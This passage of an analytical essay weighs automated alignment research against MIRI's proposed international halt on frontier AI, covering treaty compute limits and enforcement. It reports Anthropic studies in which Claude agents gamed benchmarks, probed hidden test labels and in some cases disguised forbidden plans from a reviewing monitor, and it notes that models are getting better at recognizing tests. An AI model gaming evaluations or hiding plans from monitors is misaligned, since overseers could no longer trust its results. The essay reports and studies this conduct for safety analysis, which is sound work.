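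In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested getting around this problem by automating the checkable research first and using it to get better at checking the rest. Some research is easy to check because everyone can see whether a number went up. Most empirical science is less clear-cut, but people who disagree about an experiment can run another. People can only think and argue about what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or overall safety strategy, and they have a weak record of settling disputes that way. He thinks much alignment research is empirical and that AIs could do a huge amount of it, including testing ways to supervise AIs, examining the insides of neural networks, and studying how behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. People could then judge the process that produced a piece of conceptual research as well as the research itself.

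Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances. But he accepts that the safety case for it is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues single out this task as one of two that are particularly important and hard to check. On Carlsmith's route, people would have to take less on trust, since the first automated researcher need only match top human experts, but they would still have to rely largely on their own judgement when deciding whether to trust it.

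### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has tried out the easiest part of this route in two studies. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that imitates people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn from the labels. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

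$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The teacher is the small model, the student is the larger one, and the ceiling is the larger model's performance after training on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The methods transferred less well to new settings. Anthropic reported that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and that the second-best made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no gain distinguishable from noise.

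The copies also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics problems, one ignored the small model and chose whichever answer was most common. Some discovered hidden test labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. When the researchers patched the system, the copies found new ways to cheat. Still, Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify Claude's ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. This directly supports Leike, though Wen and colleagues expect that some ideas will eventually be hard to verify.

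The August study came closer to ordinary safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten failures in small models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour and get a score based on three to five public benchmarks. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero, and the researchers rejected any that clearly damaged general ability. They also hid one benchmark from the agents, and on all ten failures the top method beat the untrained model on it. The gains also carried over to larger models, including one for deception that was 4.5 times the size of the original.

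For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest favoured Claude, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For deception, Anthropic's headline figures are that Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%. But the human figure is an average across six researchers' ideas, and Anthropic puts Claude's lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

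In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated behavioural audit. The version Anthropic released closed 72%. This is the closest anyone has come to showing an AI aligning a stronger successor, but the two models are close in ability and the audit covered only the ten failures.

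Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the monitor that confirmed the cheating was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide.

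These studies show that AI can do useful alignment research well before it is dangerous. MIRI can accept that, since it already allows that weak AIs might help people interpret networks. The studies don't test whether people could check a solution for superintelligence, because people chose the failures and how to measure them in advance. A benchmark can only cover failures that someone has already noticed, in models weak enough to study safely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their paper's title reflects it better than the title of Anthropic's blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests, which makes good results harder to interpret.

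Successful predictions would be better evidence against MIRI's case. Chen and colleagues suggest using earlier generations of AI to train a model to forecast which new or rare failures the next generation will show. If its forecasts kept coming true, people would have something like the understanding that Soares wanted applicants to demonstrate.

### The first critical try

Soares's third obstacle is that a theory can pass every test and still fail in a new setting. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for centuries, but a spacecraft sent to a distant planet at near the speed of light would miss if its course were calculated that way. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A theory of AI minds could likewise fit all the laboratory data and fail once an AI had a real chance to take over.

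Yudkowsky thinks that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first try. He wrote in 2022 that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He would have accepted even an AI that might kill more than a billion people, as long as the chance of that was less than 50% and the AI could do some decisive feat of engineering.

Soares points out that Newton's theory is still good enough to put a satellite into orbit, so giving the AI a less ambitious task helps. An AI confined to alignment research would differ less from the AI tested in the laboratory than one that remakes the world's industry. A try is critical only if the AI could win, and developers can make winning harder by limiting what it can access. In 2022 Leike expected that an automated researcher would not need the internet, a lasting memory or permission to run arbitrary code.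 He admitted that such limits would not hold a very smart system that wanted to break out, but thought they would add to the safety margin for a while.

Anthropic's August agents searched the web, wrote and ran training programs, and kept a memory file between sessions. Companies will probably keep these tools as the agents improve, because they are convenient. But the agents may not need internet access. When Chen and colleagues removed it in a single run on flattery, they detected no loss in the results.

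## The halt MIRI asks for instead

MIRI thinks that if AI can't solve alignment in time, it wouldn't be enough for governments to fund more human research or regulate AI companies more strictly. MIRI came to favour a halt only recently. Until 2023 it had much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would take priority over research. It still thought political efforts would probably fail, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. Alignment research had made little progress, while the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about extinction better than MIRI expected. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI's real strength was research and that technical evidence would persuade regulators and companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

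In May 2024, MIRI summed up its objective as "Shut it Down". It wants the major powers to end the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, worldwide. Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and build coalitions. It refused because it expects ordinary political bargaining to reduce any law to an ineffective compromise, and thinks policymakers will do enough only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill their own children. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ends with the same demand. MIRI still says it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI.

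One reader of this strategy put the risk of extinction below 20% and expected AI to be very good for people alive today. The reader thought it was too early to shut down a whole field on the basis of informal arguments that had produced few testable predictions. But a government could want a halt without sharing MIRI's near-certainty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

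This argument also needs the halt to reduce the risk. Let $r$ be the risk of extinction if companies carry on, $f$ the chance that the halt fails, $c$ the risk if it fails, and $s$ the risk if it lasts until people understand alignment better. The halt reduces the risk when

$$f c + (1 - f)s < r.$$

Suppose that $r$ is 10%, $s$ is 2%, and $c$ is 15% because a secret project that broke the halt would be less careful. The halt then helps as long as its chance of failing is below about 62%. If $r$ is above 90%, as MIRI believes, a failed halt can hardly make things worse, so even a halt with poor prospects is worth trying. People who put the risk at 10% therefore have more reason than MIRI to ask whether the halt would work.

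### What the draft agreement would ban

Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, drafted the full text of a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries and would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

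| Kind of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New models | More than $10^{24}$ | Ban |
| Further training of models older than the agreement | More than $10^{23}$ | Ban |
| Medium-sized runs | From $10^{22}$ up to those limits | Approval by US and Chinese inspectors, using only techniques on an approved list |
| Small runs | Less than $10^{22}$ | No report or approval |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, so the limit was slightly below the frontier even then. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. In a talk about the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) presented the halt as a way to gain time to develop safe methods. People could keep using existing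 models, and the technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Countries would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second. To reach the limit for new models, they would need

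$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.6 \times 10^{16}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about two years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

Inspectors at the declared sites would use cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the reported work to verify the reports. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. MIRI's governance team was still investigating this method in July 2026.

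A limit on operations would not work for long if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the largest cluster safe to leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold.

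The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on training spread across unmonitored computers. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring plausible. They admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI, and that such work would be much harder to detect.

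### What people would do with the time

AI could still assist alignment research under the draft. Existing models could run on monitored chips, and small experiments like the half-hour training runs in Anthropic's August study would probably need no approval. Sixteen H100s would have to train for a week to reach the threshold for approval. But companies couldn't train the more capable automated researcher that Leike hopes for.

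The draft's article on research has no exception for alignment, so if Soares is right that alignment research also makes AI more capable, some of that research might be illegal. A new alignment method would also have to be on the approved list before anyone could try it in a medium-sized training run. Regulators could allow such work, but they would have to judge whether it helped safety more than capability.

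Scher and colleagues are less certain than MIRI is elsewhere that automated alignment research would fail. They say it "might work" if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are now, but they consider relying on it an irresponsible gamble. The case for a halt therefore depends less on the claim that AI will become lethal before it can solve alignment. A government that thought the claim was probably false could still decide that the remaining risk was too high.

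The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have solved related problems for years and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues write that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk, but they want governments to prepare for one lasting decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

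According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy, Soares and Yudkowsky think people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would prefer to use the halt to enhance human intelligence first, for example by running a detailed copy of someone's brain on a computer, and then have the smarter people work on alignment. Soares argues that enhancement is less dangerous than AI and that regulators could more easily tell whether it had worked. Others at MIRI vary in how hopeful they are about this. Critics replied that brain copying seems many decades away, and that a greatly enhanced person could also cause a catastrophe, perhaps by accident. MIRI's call for a halt doesn't depend on enhancement, but if Soares and Yudkowsky are right that enhancement has to come before alignment work, a pause of a few years would be far too short.

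MIRI also opposes letting one international project build superintelligence while everyone else stops. In a September 2025 post, MIRI (2025) judged that by far the most likely outcome would still be that everyone dies. A single project would not have to race anyone, which addresses one of MIRI's main complaints about the companies. But the project's researchers would not know how to align a superintelligence either, and they might not recognise when to stop. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored project among their possible conditions for ending the halt, so they seem to object to starting one before alignment is much better understood.

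In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), MIRI governance researchers Barnett and Scher compared the halt with three other futures: light regulation like today's, a US national project that races to control AI worldwide, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. They judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all three.

### Could governments enforce it?

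Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that better AI or new ways of developing it could weaken it. Better algorithms could do so by reducing the computation needed to train a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. If a model takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today and that number falls threefold a year, an equally capable model would fit under the $10^{24}$ limit in about four years, or about two and a half if the number falls sixfold a year. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limits on chips would slow the search for better algorithms too. Even so, a decades-long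 halt would depend heavily on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify.

A more basic assumption in the draft is also out of date. It says that, as of August 2025, just running existing AIs did not obviously seem to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. On that assumption, inspectors could concentrate on training. Now that OpenAI has an automated research intern, inspectors would also have to check whether permitted models were doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder than detecting training, and might become impossible as AI improves. A list of human researchers is also less useful now, since a secret project could use AIs instead. MIRI can reply that the problem will get worse the longer governments wait.

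Another problem is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Any country can ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council has to approve it by consensus. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to use their own intelligence services as well, but spying would not force either of them to let inspectors in.

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would allow any member to sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities when it had credible evidence of a project that broke the rules. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. The draft would also allow attacks on countries that had not joined the agreement. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and could still be attacked afterwards. The Decoder, a technology news site, says Yudkowsky's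 calls for military strikes on rogue data centres have made him one of the most controversial figures in the AI debate.

Critics' fear of war is reasonable. The precedents in the draft include the 2025 airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and neither country had nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre could start a far worse war. Scher and colleagues think that stating the threat openly would deter violations, and they would require attackers to stop once the danger had passed. Deterrence also works better if leaders believe that superintelligence would kill them too, since they then have less reason to cheat. A leader who thought their own scientists could control it would have a strong reason to build it.

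Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a halt the world would also lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor researchers. They expect a race to create a greater danger of tyranny than a halt would, since perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

### Slower development instead of a halt

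In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei opposes a general pause and proposes a much shorter delay, perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. At METR's estimated rate of progress, time horizons would not double in 90 days. The wait would give people time to test the model they were about to rely on, which MIRI's halt can't do because nobody would build that model. But if the model were already capable of lethal harm, the wait would start too late. Amodei's plan works only if people can test such a model safely and learn enough in three months to decide whether to trust it.

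Axios' *First look* (2026) reported another proposal in July, which would stretch development over "maybe a decade or so". The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, while companies in several countries slowly built more capable systems. This would give researchers a series of stronger models to study, as Christiano and MacAskill wanted. Some supporters of a slowdown complain that MIRI's agreement has no clear exit. Its defenders reply that the Council could approve new systems once someone produced convincing evidence that they were safe, and that it makes little sense to settle the details now. In that case the two plans might look similar in their later years, but they would differ greatly in the early years because the slowdown lets AI become more capable before anyone has solved alignment.

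A company could also stop by itself. MIRI's governance researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but argues against making unilateral stops the main demand. On the forum LessWrong, Charbel-Raphael argues that even a symbolic pause by one company would help, because the sacrifice would make the company's warnings more believable. The main value of such a pause would be political, since six months is far less time than MIRI thinks alignment needs.

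Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose to build up to it through smaller steps, beginning with a promise by the US and China not to be the first to launch AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later, the two governments would notify each other before large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. In October 2026, MIRI updated a memo of statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures that it interprets as showing willingness to cooperate. But agreeing to discuss AI governance is a much smaller commitment than accepting foreign inspectors in data centres.

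In the meantime, MIRI has asked since 2024 for an "off-switch", which means that governments and companies would prepare the legal powers and technical controls to stop dangerous AI development, even if they were not yet ready to use them. This request now has support inside the companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary, but did not ask it to stop AI development now. Someone would still have to decide when to use the off-switch, and MIRI's governance researchers doubt that anyone can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous.
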